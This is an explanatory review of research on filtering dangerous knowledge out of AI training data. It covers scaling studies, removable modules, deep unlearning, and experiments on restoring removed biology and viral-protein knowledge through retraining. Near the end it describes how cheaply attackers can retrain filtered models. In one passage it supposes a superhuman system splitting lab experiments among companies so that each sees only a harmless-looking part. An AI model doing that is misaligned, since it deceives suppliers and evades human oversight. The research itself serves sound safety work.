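To compare models of different sizes, Rathi and Radford used the compute slowdown, written here as s(C). A filtered model trained with compute C performs on the forget domain like an unfiltered one trained with C/s(C). They measured the filtered model's prediction error on medical papers, then found how much compute unfiltered models needed to reach the same error. The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters it was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal.

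The 7,000-fold slowdown is probably less exact than it looks. Compute in these experiments grows roughly with the square of model size, so the largest model used only about 900 times as much as the smallest, which had 61 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore puts the filtered model below that range, and the figure depends on extrapolating the curve for unfiltered models.

Still, the largest filtered models had clearly lost a lot of medical knowledge. They scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores on other subjects barely changed, apart from a slight drop in biology after token filtering. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly answered that it comes from contaminated food. The model trained with document filtering also mentioned food but named the wrong microbes, and one trained with token filtering attributed botulism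 to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

Filtering has to start early. When Rathi and Radford left medical text in for the first 40% of training, filtering became about ten times less effective. A developer can't save money by filtering only the last part of the data.

### GRAM from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

The removable neurons that GRAM adds to each layer form one module per dual-use category. Each module is a much smaller version of the layer's main block of neurons, which is called an MLP, and the output of the enlarged block is

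h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σ m_i · E_i(h_in)

where h_in is the input, E_core is the general MLP and E_i is the module for category i. The switch m_i is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off, so deleting a module just removes its term from the sum.

During training, the virology module is on whenever the model reads labelled virology text, and it always learns from that text. The general weights learn from it only some of the time, with a probability the developer sets. Roland and colleagues set this probability at 50% in the tests on dual-use data. A lower probability keeps more virology out of the general weights, but also makes the model worse at virology when the module is on, because the general weights have learned less that the module can build on.

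Training on general text always updates the general weights, and a randomly chosen module is sometimes switched on too. When modules were never switched on for general text during training, switching one on later made the model worse at that text.

Roland and colleagues scored each model by its compute ratio, the fraction of the unfiltered model's training run needed to reach the same prediction error. A ratio of 1 means the model predicts as well as the finished unfiltered model, and 0.5 means it predicts as well as the unfiltered model did halfway through training.

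They first tried GRAM on children's stories, using a model with 26 million parameters and four removable topics. Given an opening in which a boy wakes before dawn to a strange whirring noise, the model had him find a small alien in his yard when the module for aliens was on, and tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. The compute ratio on removed topics was 0.77 for GRAM and 0.78 for filtering, and a little retraining on those topics raised them to 0.86 and 0.87. For MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the topics being removed, retraining raised the ratio from 0.84 to 0.98, which is almost complete recovery.

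The next test used models with 800 million parameters and more realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each subject made up about 0.25% of the training text. GRAM closely matched filtering in what it kept and removed, but needed only one training run instead of five. Retraining again reversed most of MaxEnt's unlearning.

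A simpler method did about as well as GRAM. It trains a model on filtered data and then adds each dual-use subject through a detachable set of weights called a LoRA adapter. But the adapters interfered with each other when several were on at once, while GRAM's modules worked well together. GRAM also removed more than filtering when half the training data had no labels.

Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. As the models grew, the compute ratio on the removed subjects fell, while performance on general text and virology stayed close to the unfiltered model's. GRAM's results were close to filtering's at every size. They did only one run at each of the two largest sizes, and at 5 billion parameters GRAM did better on virology than expected from the trend, which they attribute to a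 change in how they trained that model.

The gaps were much smaller than Rathi and Radford's. In a side experiment with 200 million parameters, GRAM's ratio on removed subjects was 0.69, which corresponds to a slowdown of less than 1.5. The two measures aren't directly comparable. Rathi and Radford compared their filtered models with smaller models that had finished training, whereas Roland and colleagues used a full-sized model partway through its run. A large model early in training needs more compute to reach a given prediction error than a smaller model that has finished training, so Roland and colleagues' measure gives a smaller slowdown for the same error. They also removed much less, because they labelled text by its source. A web page about viruses counted as general text even when they filtered out virology papers.

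### Falling behind while getting better

Roland and colleagues caution in their post announcing GRAM that bigger models are still better at the forgotten subjects in absolute terms. The gap between these models and unfiltered models of the same size widens because the unfiltered models improve even faster.

For example, suppose a developer increases training compute a hundredfold, and the slowdown rises from 100 to 1,000. The filtered model used to match an unfiltered one trained with a hundredth of the original compute, and it now matches one trained with a tenth of it. On the forget domain, it has improved as much as an unfiltered model would with ten times the compute, even though the slowdown is ten times as large.

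More generally, suppose s(C) grows in proportion to C^g. The filtered model then matches an unfiltered one whose compute, C/s(C), grows in proportion to C^(1−g). As C grows, the filtered model gets better at the forget domain if g is below 1, stays the same if g is 1, and gets worse if g is above 1.

The existing results suggest that g is below 1. In terms of the earlier scaling exponents, a without filtering and b with it, g = 1 − b/a, so g is below 1 whenever b is positive, meaning that more compute still reduces the filtered model's error. Rathi and Radford's filtered models kept improving at medicine as they grew, though more slowly than unfiltered ones.

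This matters because the danger from misuse depends mostly on absolute ability. A filtered model that can guide someone through making a pathogen is dangerous even if an unfiltered model of the same size would give better guidance. The relative gap would matter more to an attacker who could choose between the two, but that attacker would choose the unfiltered one.

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) helps explain why both things happen at once. In one experiment, Marosi and Antal trained models to predict chess moves but withheld the training signal for some or all of the positions where the king was in check. They compared models that were equally good at predicting everything else, so that differences in general chess ability wouldn't affect the results.

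They found that the odds of a legal reply to check followed a simple rule:

odds(f) = f · odds(1) + (1 − f) · odds(0)

Here f is the share of the check positions that the model learned from, so odds(1) is for a model that learned from all of them and odds(0) is for one that learned from none. Even odds(0) is above zero, because a model learns something about escaping check from the rest of chess. Early in training, odds(0) was about 13% of odds(1). As both models improved at the rest of chess, that figure fell to about 1.4%. The gap widened because direct practice became increasingly valuable compared with what a model could learn elsewhere.

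Other models were trained only on games without check, but the larger ones still handled check better. Marosi and Antal tested them on pairs of positions with the same two moves, one legal only in the first position and the other only in the second. A model with 9.7 million parameters preferred the legal move for both positions in 65% of pairs, and one with 163 million did so in 78%. Fully trained models did so in 93% to 97%. Many of the pairs came from the same games, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

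Marosi and Antal conclude that filtering delays a capability. Models trained on only 10% of the check positions needed to be better at the rest of chess before they reached a given standard at handling check, and this delay hardly changed between 9.7 million and 3 billion parameters. The rule for the odds also predicted how well a 7-billion-parameter model would know countries' capitals, but it needed adjustments to fit other skills. Escaping check follows from the rules of chess, so it is easier to pick up indirectly than an isolated fact about a pathogen.

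### How long a delay might last

If filtering delays a capability, the practical question is how long the delay lasts. As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose developers increase training compute fivefold every year and the slowdown stays fixed at s. A filtered model then reaches today's unfiltered level once it has s times today's compute, which takes log s / log 5 years. That is about 5.5 years if s is 7,000 and about 2.1 years if s is 30.

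Token removal produces a slowdown more than 200 times as large as document filtering does, but the resulting delay is only about 2.6 times as long, because each doubling of the slowdown adds about five months.

Better algorithms shorten the delay by letting developers get more out of the same compute. If algorithms also became three times as efficient every year, effective compute would grow fifteenfold a year. A slowdown that rises with compute lengthens the delay, because the compute the filtered model needs to catch up grows as developers scale it up. If the slowdown s grows in proportion to C^g, the delay is the original one divided by 1 − g.

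| Assumption | Delay if s starts at 7,000 | Delay if s starts at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows fivefold a year, s fixed | 5.5 years | 2.1 years |
| The same, with algorithms three times as efficient each year | 3.3 years | 1.3 years |
| Compute grows fivefold a year, g = 0.5 | 11.0 years | 4.2 years |
| Better algorithms and g = 0.5 together | 6.5 years | 2.5 years |

The result is very sensitive to g. If g were 0.8, the 5.5 years would become more than 27, and if g were 1, the filtered model would never catch up. Developers would therefore learn more from measuring g accurately on larger models than from measuring another large slowdown at a single model size.

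Nobody knows the right starting value of s for a leading model either. If the slowdown kept rising beyond the sizes that Rathi and Radford tested, it could already be well above 7,000. But their figure is for medicine, and a narrower subject might have a much smaller slowdown. The calculation also assumes that better algorithms help filtered and unfiltered models equally. Algorithms that learn more from each example might help a filtered model more, because it has few relevant examples left.

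### Resistance to retraining

A widening gap doesn't necessarily make a filtered model harder to retrain. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models needed a smaller share of their original training compute to catch up with the unfiltered model on medical text. Unlearning's resistance to retraining fell even faster with scale. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations, needed one-thirteenth as many tokens to recover as one trained with token removal.

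In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) independently repeated the medical experiments and counted the tokens directly. They also tested a more aggressive method, suppression during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered data, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the removed medical documents.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
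|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 230,000 | 2,090,000 |

The figures are the number of medical tokens each model needed to match the unfiltered one. For document filtering, the number stayed roughly flat at about the length of a novel, even though the largest model had trained on about nine times as much text as the smallest. For token filtering, it rose slightly, but Glarou and Jaggi filtered more heavily at the largest size, which may explain some of the rise. Only suppression clearly made larger models harder to retrain than smaller ones.

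The extra error from document filtering on medical exam questions also didn't grow with model size, staying between 1.24 and 1.39 at all four sizes. This is consistent with Rathi and Radford, because reducing error by a fixed amount takes more compute in a larger model, so a constant gap in error can still mean a growing slowdown. But the apparent benefit of scale depends heavily on the measure.

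Roland and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about retraining. They retrained every model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, and the larger models recovered less of the unfiltered model's performance. They had expected something like this, since a fixed sample is a smaller share of what a larger unfiltered model learned from.

The two studies also set different targets for filtered models to match. Roland and colleagues' unfiltered model had trained on papers from the same sources as the test. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had trained on web pages, so a filtered model could probably catch up with it on medical papers partly by learning how such papers are written. Glarou and Jaggi's counts may therefore understate how much text a model would need to regain medical knowledge.

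Marosi and Antal found that a withheld skill became easier to regain as a model improved at everything else. In their account, general progress both widens the gap left by filtering and makes it easier to close. As models scale, filtering could therefore look stronger in tests of the released model while becoming weaker against an attacker who has the missing data.

### Limits of the evidence

The largest model in the GRAM experiments had 5 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford's had 1.8 billion. Both are much smaller than the leading systems of 2026, let alone superhuman ones. The trends are fairly consistent over the sizes tested, but a developer who relied on them would be extrapolating far beyond those sizes.

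The subjects removed are also stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Medicine is broad and has a distinctive vocabulary, and removing it took out nearly a fifth of the documents. The knowledge needed for a weapon is much narrower, so more of the neighbouring science would remain for a model to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, but results at a single size can't show how the effect changes with scale.

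The scaling results measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it can complete a task. Rathi and Radford tried exam questions on their smaller models, but even the unfiltered models scored too low for a meaningful comparison. They therefore have exam scores only at the largest size, and Roland and colleagues have none. Prediction error is usually a good guide to ability, but it is an average over every word, and a dangerous procedure might depend on a few details that barely affect that average.

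None of these models had learned to reason at length or use tools, which is the most serious gap in the evidence about superhuman systems. Rathi and Radford gave their largest models some basic training in conversation and answering questions, and Roland and colleagues stopped after pretraining. The slowdown therefore measures what a model can predict immediately. A model that could work on a medical question for an hour, or look up the answer, might lose far less from the same filtering.

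## Whether a model can work out what was removed

Pessimists argue that a capable enough model will work out whatever its developers remove. It could do this during training, by learning from hints in the remaining text, or later, by reasoning from what it knows. Researchers have tested both possibilities, but mostly on harmless subjects and on models far weaker than a superhuman system.

### Piecing together scattered evidence

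*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model could learn a censored fact from documents that each gave away only a little of it. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 further training on thousands of statements about the distance and direction of known cities from a place called "City 50337". The place was Paris, but no document said so, and every known city was at least 2,000 km away. They then asked the model to name the place, without showing it the documents or letting it reason in writing. Across five hidden cities and ten training runs, the model gave the right name 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had inferred to answer a question about what people ate there, giving the correct food a 57% probability even though the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

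Models also inferred simple functions from pairs of inputs and outputs, and could write some of them, such as x + 14, as code. In another task, each model saw the results of individual flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. The answers of 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models showed which coin they had seen. Telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined evidence from many documents.

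The models did poorly when nothing in the data named the hidden thing. One task mixed the outputs of two functions without labelling either, and the models then had to pick out the right pair. They did better than guessing, but not by enough to be reliable. Real filtering is more like this task than the cities task, because nothing in a filtered dataset marks where something was removed.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models. This suggests that the ability improves with scale, although the models may differ in other ways. Treutlein and colleagues doubted that 2024 models could infer dangerous knowledge this way, because it would require much more complex reasoning.

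Those models also used their evidence very inefficiently. Someone with a map needs about three distances to locate a city, and the models had about 5,000 statements for each city. A better learner could probably work out the same thing from far fewer hints, which matters because a good filter leaves few hints about what it removed.

Later studies have mostly looked at what models can infer about behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes one in which models trained to make risky choices could then describe themselves as risky. Such inferences are much simpler than reconstructing a technical procedure, where one wrong step can ruin the result.

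### How many related facts have to go

If a model can combine facts, removing one of them may achieve very little. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tried to measure how much more has to go. One of their invented facts is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. It follows from two others, that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. They call a fact deeply unlearned only if it no longer follows from what the model still knows. In symbols, the target fact k must satisfy

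k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where K is everything the model knew, U is what the developer removed, R is a set of rules for drawing conclusions, and Ω is everything that follows from the remaining facts under those rules.

The test used 100 invented people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. Removing one relationship so that a model couldn't deduce it from other facts could require removing more than ten facts. The researchers tried to remove 55 relationships, one at a time, using four unlearning methods on four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. No method could remove 80% of the necessary facts while keeping 80% of the others. The best result kept 77% of the others, so removing one relationship also removed nearly a quarter of the facts the model should have kept.

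Three of the four methods worked better on the larger models. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models connect related facts more closely, so removing one also weakens its neighbours. This is some evidence against the pessimists' view that deletion gets harder as models improve. However, the researchers worked out what followed from the remaining facts themselves instead of asking the models to do it. Their scores therefore measure what a perfect reasoner could recover using those 48 rules, and a larger model that lost more facts might still make better use of the rest.

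The same problem arises with real-world facts. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) extracted linked facts of this kind from language models and found that unlearning had often been much less effective than it seemed once they counted what could be inferred from the related facts.

In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove 100 facts about Harry Potter characters from two newer and larger open models, Qwen3.5 (27 billion parameters) and Gemma 4 (31 billion). They searched each model for supporting paths, which are sets of facts that together imply a fact targeted for removal. For example, the names of Ron and Ginny Weasley's parents imply that Ron and Ginny are siblings.

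Deleting every supporting fact may be excessive, since a path fails as soon as one of its facts is gone. Their alternative is a minimum cut, the cheapest set of facts C that breaks every known path:

minimise Σ u(t) over the facts t in C, such that C contains at least one fact from every path

Here u(t) is the model's confidence in fact t, so the method tends to delete facts with lower confidence. The results below are for Gemma with gradient ascent, an unlearning method that trains the model to give the unwanted text a lower probability.

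| What the developer deletes | How far the paths weaken (0 to 1) | Answers about nearby facts that stay the same | Score on a reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100% | 81.4% |
| The targets | 0.55 | 88.8% | 74.0% |
| The targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| The targets and a minimum cut | 0.69 | 90.5% | 69.8% |

Deleting all the support severely damaged Gemma, as pessimists would predict. But Qwen kept nearly all of its reasoning ability and most of its related knowledge after the same treatment, so damage this severe isn't inevitable.

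The deletion worked less well with more targets. On Qwen, the average score for weakening the paths fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, and a dangerous subject would contain many more facts than that. Wang and colleagues think their search may have missed more of the paths to the additional targets. Even with 100 targets, it found only about half as many valid paths in Gemma as a separate map of the books did. A developer can cut only the paths that someone has found, and a superhuman system might find others.

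### Reinventing a deleted algorithm

A model may also re-derive knowledge while it reasons about a question. Maccoby and Wang say unlearning in a reasoning model must also prevent this. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested most directly whether models can re-derive knowledge, in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* They took 20 well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route, and used unlearning to stop three models from recalling them, one algorithm at a time. They then gave each model a programming problem that required the missing algorithm, with a time limit designed to rule out slower solutions. The models could run code and had 128 attempts at each algorithm for each level of hint. After a failed submission, a second copy of the model tried to diagnose the mistake.

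| Model | Success with no hint | With a general hint | With step-by-step instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, ordinary version | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Without hints, none of the models ever recovered nine of the 20 algorithms. Between them, the models recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms that a programming site rated as easier, but none of the six it rated as hardest. Feedback on failed attempts raised the success rate of the reasoning version of Qwen from 20.5% to 30.1%, but the model still recovered only half of the algorithms. More attempts helped it get familiar kinds of ideas right but did not lead it to new kinds.

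Unlearning tends to hide knowledge rather than erase it, so the models may have remembered some of the algorithms they seemed to reinvent. After Gemma supposedly forgot Dijkstra's algorithm, it still revealed something about the algorithm on about a quarter of test questions, then "reinvented" it in 88% of attempts. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an approximate upper bound on what the models can reinvent.

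But unlearning can also damage a model. Gemma's score on a mathematics competition fell from 82% to 46% after it unlearned one of the algorithms it later failed to recover, so that failure may partly reflect a weaker model. The step-by-step instructions restored much of the models' performance, which is some reassurance.

In a separate experiment, the researchers stopped four models from writing the algorithms' names, without changing the models' weights. Their success rate fell by 23 percentage points on average. The models evidently relied heavily on remembering a named method, even at sizes of up to 31 billion parameters.

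These results are good evidence that a small model that can reason and run code doesn't automatically re-derive what was removed. They can't show the limits of this ability in much stronger systems, and the pattern of failures is what we would expect if more capable models could recover harder algorithms.

### What reasoning can and can't recover

Unlike many facts about the world, an algorithm can be worked out with only time and paper. Conditional description length, written K(x | M), is one way to make this distinction precise. It is the length in bits of the shortest instructions that would produce the missing knowledge x from M, the knowledge that remains in the model.

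Suppose x is the proof of a theorem, and the model knows the axioms and the statement to be proved. A very short instruction, "check every possible proof in order of length until one works", is enough to produce x, so K(x | M) is close to zero however hard the theorem is. But if x is a randomly chosen six-digit code, there are a million possibilities, so about 20 bits are missing (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9). Reasoning can't reduce this number, so a superhuman system has the same one-in-a-million chance of guessing the code as anyone else.

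Description length measures how much information is missing, not how hard an answer is to find. Strassen's algorithm, a fast way to multiply matrices, follows entirely from school algebra, yet none of Zhao and colleagues' models reinvented it without hints. Gemma succeeded 88% of the time when given step-by-step instructions. Greater intelligence should help a great deal with this kind of search, but information that is missing altogether has to come from outside the model.

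A model may be able to derive even an arbitrary fact from other facts, which is easy to overlook. Nobody could deduce from first principles which city a researcher had labelled "City 50337", but it could be identified from its distances to other cities. Similarly, someone's siblings can be identified from their parents' names. Whether a model can derive something therefore depends on what other information the developer left in.

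Marosi and Antal found evidence of this in models trained without particular skills. A model that gives the right answer a probability of p lacks about −log₂ p bits of the information needed to give that answer, at least before it reasons. One of their models learned a text notation for molecules in which digits mark where a ring of atoms closes, but it was not trained to predict those digits. It gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004, so it lacked about 11 bits. Using digits this way is a human convention, and the rest of the training data apparently gave little indication of it.

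By contrast, chess models trained only on games without check were good at choosing among the legal replies to a check. Their first choice matched the player's actual move in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models with full training. Evidently, a good reply to check is good mostly for the same reasons as any other good move.

They also scrambled the correct replies to check, so that models had to learn an arbitrary rule instead of the real one. New models learned both rules equally quickly, but models that already knew the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the scrambled rule. A 7-billion-parameter model needed 12 times as much data to learn scrambled capitals of countries as real ones, even though capitals look like arbitrary facts. Ordinary text about a country probably contains many clues to its capital. These experiments measure how quickly a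 model learns when given the answers, so they don't show that it could work them out by reasoning alone.

### Where real subjects fall

Knowledge of software flaws is probably among the easiest to re-derive. A flaw is a property of the program, so anyone with a copy has all the information needed to find it, and they can test a guess almost immediately. If 20 bits of information are missing, there are about a million possibilities. A computer that checks 1,000 a second can try them all in about 17 minutes, while a laboratory that needs a day for each check would take more than 2,700 years. Filtering everything written about hacking out of the training data would therefore give limited protection from a system that understood programs well and could run them. Some useful information, such as the layout of a company's private network, isn't in the program, but it usually isn't in the training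 data either.

A model can do mathematics without a laboratory. If Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis stands, Claude has helped to solve a previously unsolved problem. Re-deriving a known theorem should usually be easier. Models have also helped to find better algorithms. Zhao and colleagues mention FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which are built around language models and beat the best human-designed methods on selected tasks.

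The failure of a 12-billion-parameter model is therefore weak evidence of what the best systems can do with a well-defined problem. But unlike in much of science, the problem in these discoveries was stated exactly, and a computer could check a proposed answer. Alpöge, who worked with Claude, is also an expert, so the result doesn't show what a novice could do with it. Most importantly, none of the missing information was a measurement of the physical world.

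Much of biology can't yet be calculated from physics. The effect of a small genetic change on a living organism depends on so many interactions that researchers have to grow the organism and see. Laboratory work also takes hands-on skill that people often learn from each other and never write down. Filtering can't remove this knowledge because it was never in the text, so an unfiltered model may not have it either. Chemistry falls in between. Theory can suggest how to make a molecule, but chemists still have to try the reaction to see how well it works.

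Even so, a filtered model would keep the published results of many ordinary biology experiments, and some of these may imply what the filter removed. Removal should therefore work best for specific experimental findings that can't easily be inferred from the remaining data, and worst for general methods and anything a computer can test.

### Intelligence, data and experiments

Some people doubt that greater intelligence can make up for missing data at all. Chaotic systems, such as the weather, are the clearest example. In these systems small errors grow exponentially, so a forecast that starts with an error of e₀ has an error after time t of about

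e(t) = e₀ · 2^(t/d)

where d is the time it takes the error to double. If errors double every day and a forecaster can tolerate one 1,000 times as large as the initial error, the forecast is useful for about ten days. Making it useful for 20 days requires measurements 1,000 times as precise. A superhuman forecaster with the original measurements would run into the same limit, even with a perfect model of the atmosphere.

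This is a sound argument against omniscience, but it doesn't show that much dangerous knowledge is beyond a model's reach. An attacker rarely needs to predict the exact course of a chaotic process, just as an engineer can design an engine without predicting every swirl of gas inside it. The more important limit is that many of the relevant quantities are unknown until someone measures them.

Better reasoning can sometimes extract more from old measurements. Researchers once had to determine each protein's structure in a laboratory, which could take years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can now predict many structures from the proteins' genetic sequences, but it learned to do so from structures that experimenters had already measured. Progress like this can let models work out more about a subject while still requiring the original data.

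A superhuman system could also obtain new data by designing experiments, and this is the best reply to the argument from missing data. An experiment with k equally likely outcomes provides log₂ k bits, so a yes-or-no test provides at most one bit. Finding the right candidate among a million takes about half a million tests on average if each test checks one candidate, but only 20 if each test can be designed to rule out half of those remaining. At one test a day, the first approach would take more than 1,300 years and the second less than three weeks.

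Real experiments are noisy, and in biology they rarely divide the possibilities so neatly, so even a superhuman researcher would usually need many more experiments than the minimum. Laboratories can run many tests at once, but that doesn't make cells grow faster. The time saved by better design probably varies enormously from one question to another.

A system without a laboratory would also need a willing user, a robotic laboratory or a testing company to do the experiments. It could divide the work between several companies so that each saw only a harmless-looking part. But it would still have to order materials and wait for results, which would give suppliers and laboratories a chance to notice what it was doing. Organising a research programme would be a serious obstacle for a novice who had hoped to get instructions from a chatbot, but a state with its own laboratories and trained staff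 would find it much easier.

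## Whether removed knowledge can be put back from outside

An attacker who already has the missing material can skip the hard work of re-deriving it. They can train the model on the material, if they have access to the weights or a fine-tuning service, or they can put it in the prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried both on models whose training data they had filtered. Filtering held up fairly well when they trained the models on the material, but badly when they put it in the prompt.

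### Filtering biology out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues wanted models that knew little of the biology that WMDP tests. They had a language model pick out 6,178 technical terms from papers on the subject, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. In a test, this method caught about 98% of the relevant documents but also many harmless ones, so they trained a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents.

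They trained each model from scratch with 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens and the same settings, so that only the data differed. Their strong filter removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main part of pretraining. Their weak filter used the classifier to keep harmless scientific documents that the word list had flagged in a final stage with more scientific text. Even if the classifier had checked flagged documents in every stage, filtering would have added less than 1% to the training compute.

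A model can score above chance on WMDP's biology questions without knowing the answers. Always picking the longest option scores 46%, and three other language models could all answer about a third of the questions from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues removed that third. They also made a second test that never shows the model the four options together and instead counts the one it assigns the highest probability as its answer. Random guessing scores 25% on either test.

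| Model | Multiple choice | Options scored separately | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models scored near chance only on the second test. On multiple choice, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of what they kept may be skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology, but the table doesn't show how much.

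The unfiltered model also had little knowledge of biology. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions. The experiment therefore can't show how well filtering would work on a model that would otherwise have expert knowledge.

### Retraining the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the removed subjects, which was more than in any comparable test they knew of. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one.

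Circuit breaking did much worse. Like RMU, it changes a finished model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal activity. A little retraining on the biology papers undid it, and so did retraining on unrelated Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores didn't change after the Wikipedia training. This is an advantage for open-weight models, because people who download them often retrain them for harmless purposes. It also means that an attacker needs relevant data to restore the removed knowledge.

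In a University of Oxford announcement (2025), Stephen Casper, the paper's joint first author, said the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This overstates the result, since retraining did raise the scores. In a summary for EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, O'Brien and colleagues claim only that the filtered model resists retraining. They don't expect filtering to survive unlimited retraining on good data, but hope it will be enough against attackers who have little data.

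The retraining was small by an attacker's standards, using about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, but they think getting the data would be harder. WMDP's questions and documents cost over $200,000 to create, and they are only harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. However, nobody knows how good an attacker's data would have to be.

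The team also tried teaching the filtered models false biology. They had Claude rewrite the papers to include errors, then added the results to the training data. This didn't clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores. The team suspects that text resembling biology, even with false content, helped the models exploit the test's format.

### Putting viruses back into protein models

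In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study partly from AISI, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) examined the same problem in protein language models. These models read the chain of amino acids that makes up a protein and learn by filling in amino acids that researchers have hidden. Biologists use them to predict, for example, whether a mutation will damage a protein.

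Developers typically release these models with open weights and have mostly relied on filtering the training data as a safeguard. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

Maiwald and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, with and without viral proteins. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the sequences. Filtering hardly affected the models' predictions about non-viral proteins, but it hurt their predictions about viral proteins, especially in larger models.

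One test measured how well the models' predictions about mutations correlated with laboratory measurements, with 1 being a perfect correlation. From the smallest model size to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and by 0.071 for the filtered model, which is 36% as much (confidence interval 13% to 60%). As in the language models, the filtered model improved with size but fell further behind the unfiltered one.

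The protection was very uneven. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the extra error when the largest model filled in hidden amino acids. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so filtering could remove the most ability there. Filtering made almost no difference on mutations in the influenza family. A developer who looked only at the average could badly misjudge which viruses the filter covered.

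Further training on the removed sequences then restored nearly all the lost performance. The table gives the computing cost of matching the unfiltered model at filling in hidden amino acids. Maiwald and colleagues give the dollar figure for the largest model. The other figures are calculated from the compute they report, at their price of $4 an hour for a leading AI chip.

| Parameters | Cost of restoring performance |
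|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 |

Maiwald and colleagues think the cost of restoring removed knowledge could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Part of the increase occurs simply because larger models use more compute per token. The largest model used 4.1 times as much compute per token as the next largest. After adjusting for that, it needed between 0.7 and 1.4 times as much data, so the amount of data needed may not have risen. If that amount stayed constant for larger models, restoring a model 1,000 times larger would cost $47,000 to $79,000. This is a long extrapolation, but many individuals couldn't afford that much, while any state could.

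An attacker may not need the removed data to restore some of the ability. Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed, and its predictions about viral mutations improved. The training closed 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model on one set of tests and 33% on another whose proteins were unrelated to the training data. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one remained behind.

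Scale Labs reports similar problems with filtering in open-weight biological models. In some cases, further training quickly recovered the excluded knowledge. Simple tests of a model's internal activity also suggested that the model might contain some dual-use information even without retraining.

Encouragingly, narrower filters mostly affected performance on the viral families they removed, so a model seems to need data from a family to perform well on it. Controlling access to data on dangerous viruses could therefore slow attackers down, although most of the relevant sequences are already public.

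### Resistant or not durable

O'Brien and colleagues call filtering tamper-resistant, and Maiwald and colleagues call it "not durable", but their results differ less than these descriptions suggest. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a retraining run like O'Brien's would cost about $50 for someone who already had the data. That run didn't fully restore the removed knowledge, but a longer one would still be cheap. Restoring the largest protein model took up to 1.3 billion tokens, about four times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used.

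The studies differ partly in the standards they use. Filtering looks very robust compared with circuit breaking. But an attacker cares about the cost, which is under $100 in both studies and so not much of a barrier.

The experiments also differed in ways that affect the results:

- A token in a protein model is a single amino acid, which carries less information than a typical word, so the two token counts aren't comparable.
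- O'Brien and colleagues' model was more than twice the size of the largest protein model. If larger models are harder to restore, that would explain some of its resistance.
- Both teams gave their attackers good data for free. For proteins this is realistic, because anyone can download the sequences. For weapons-related biology it may not be.
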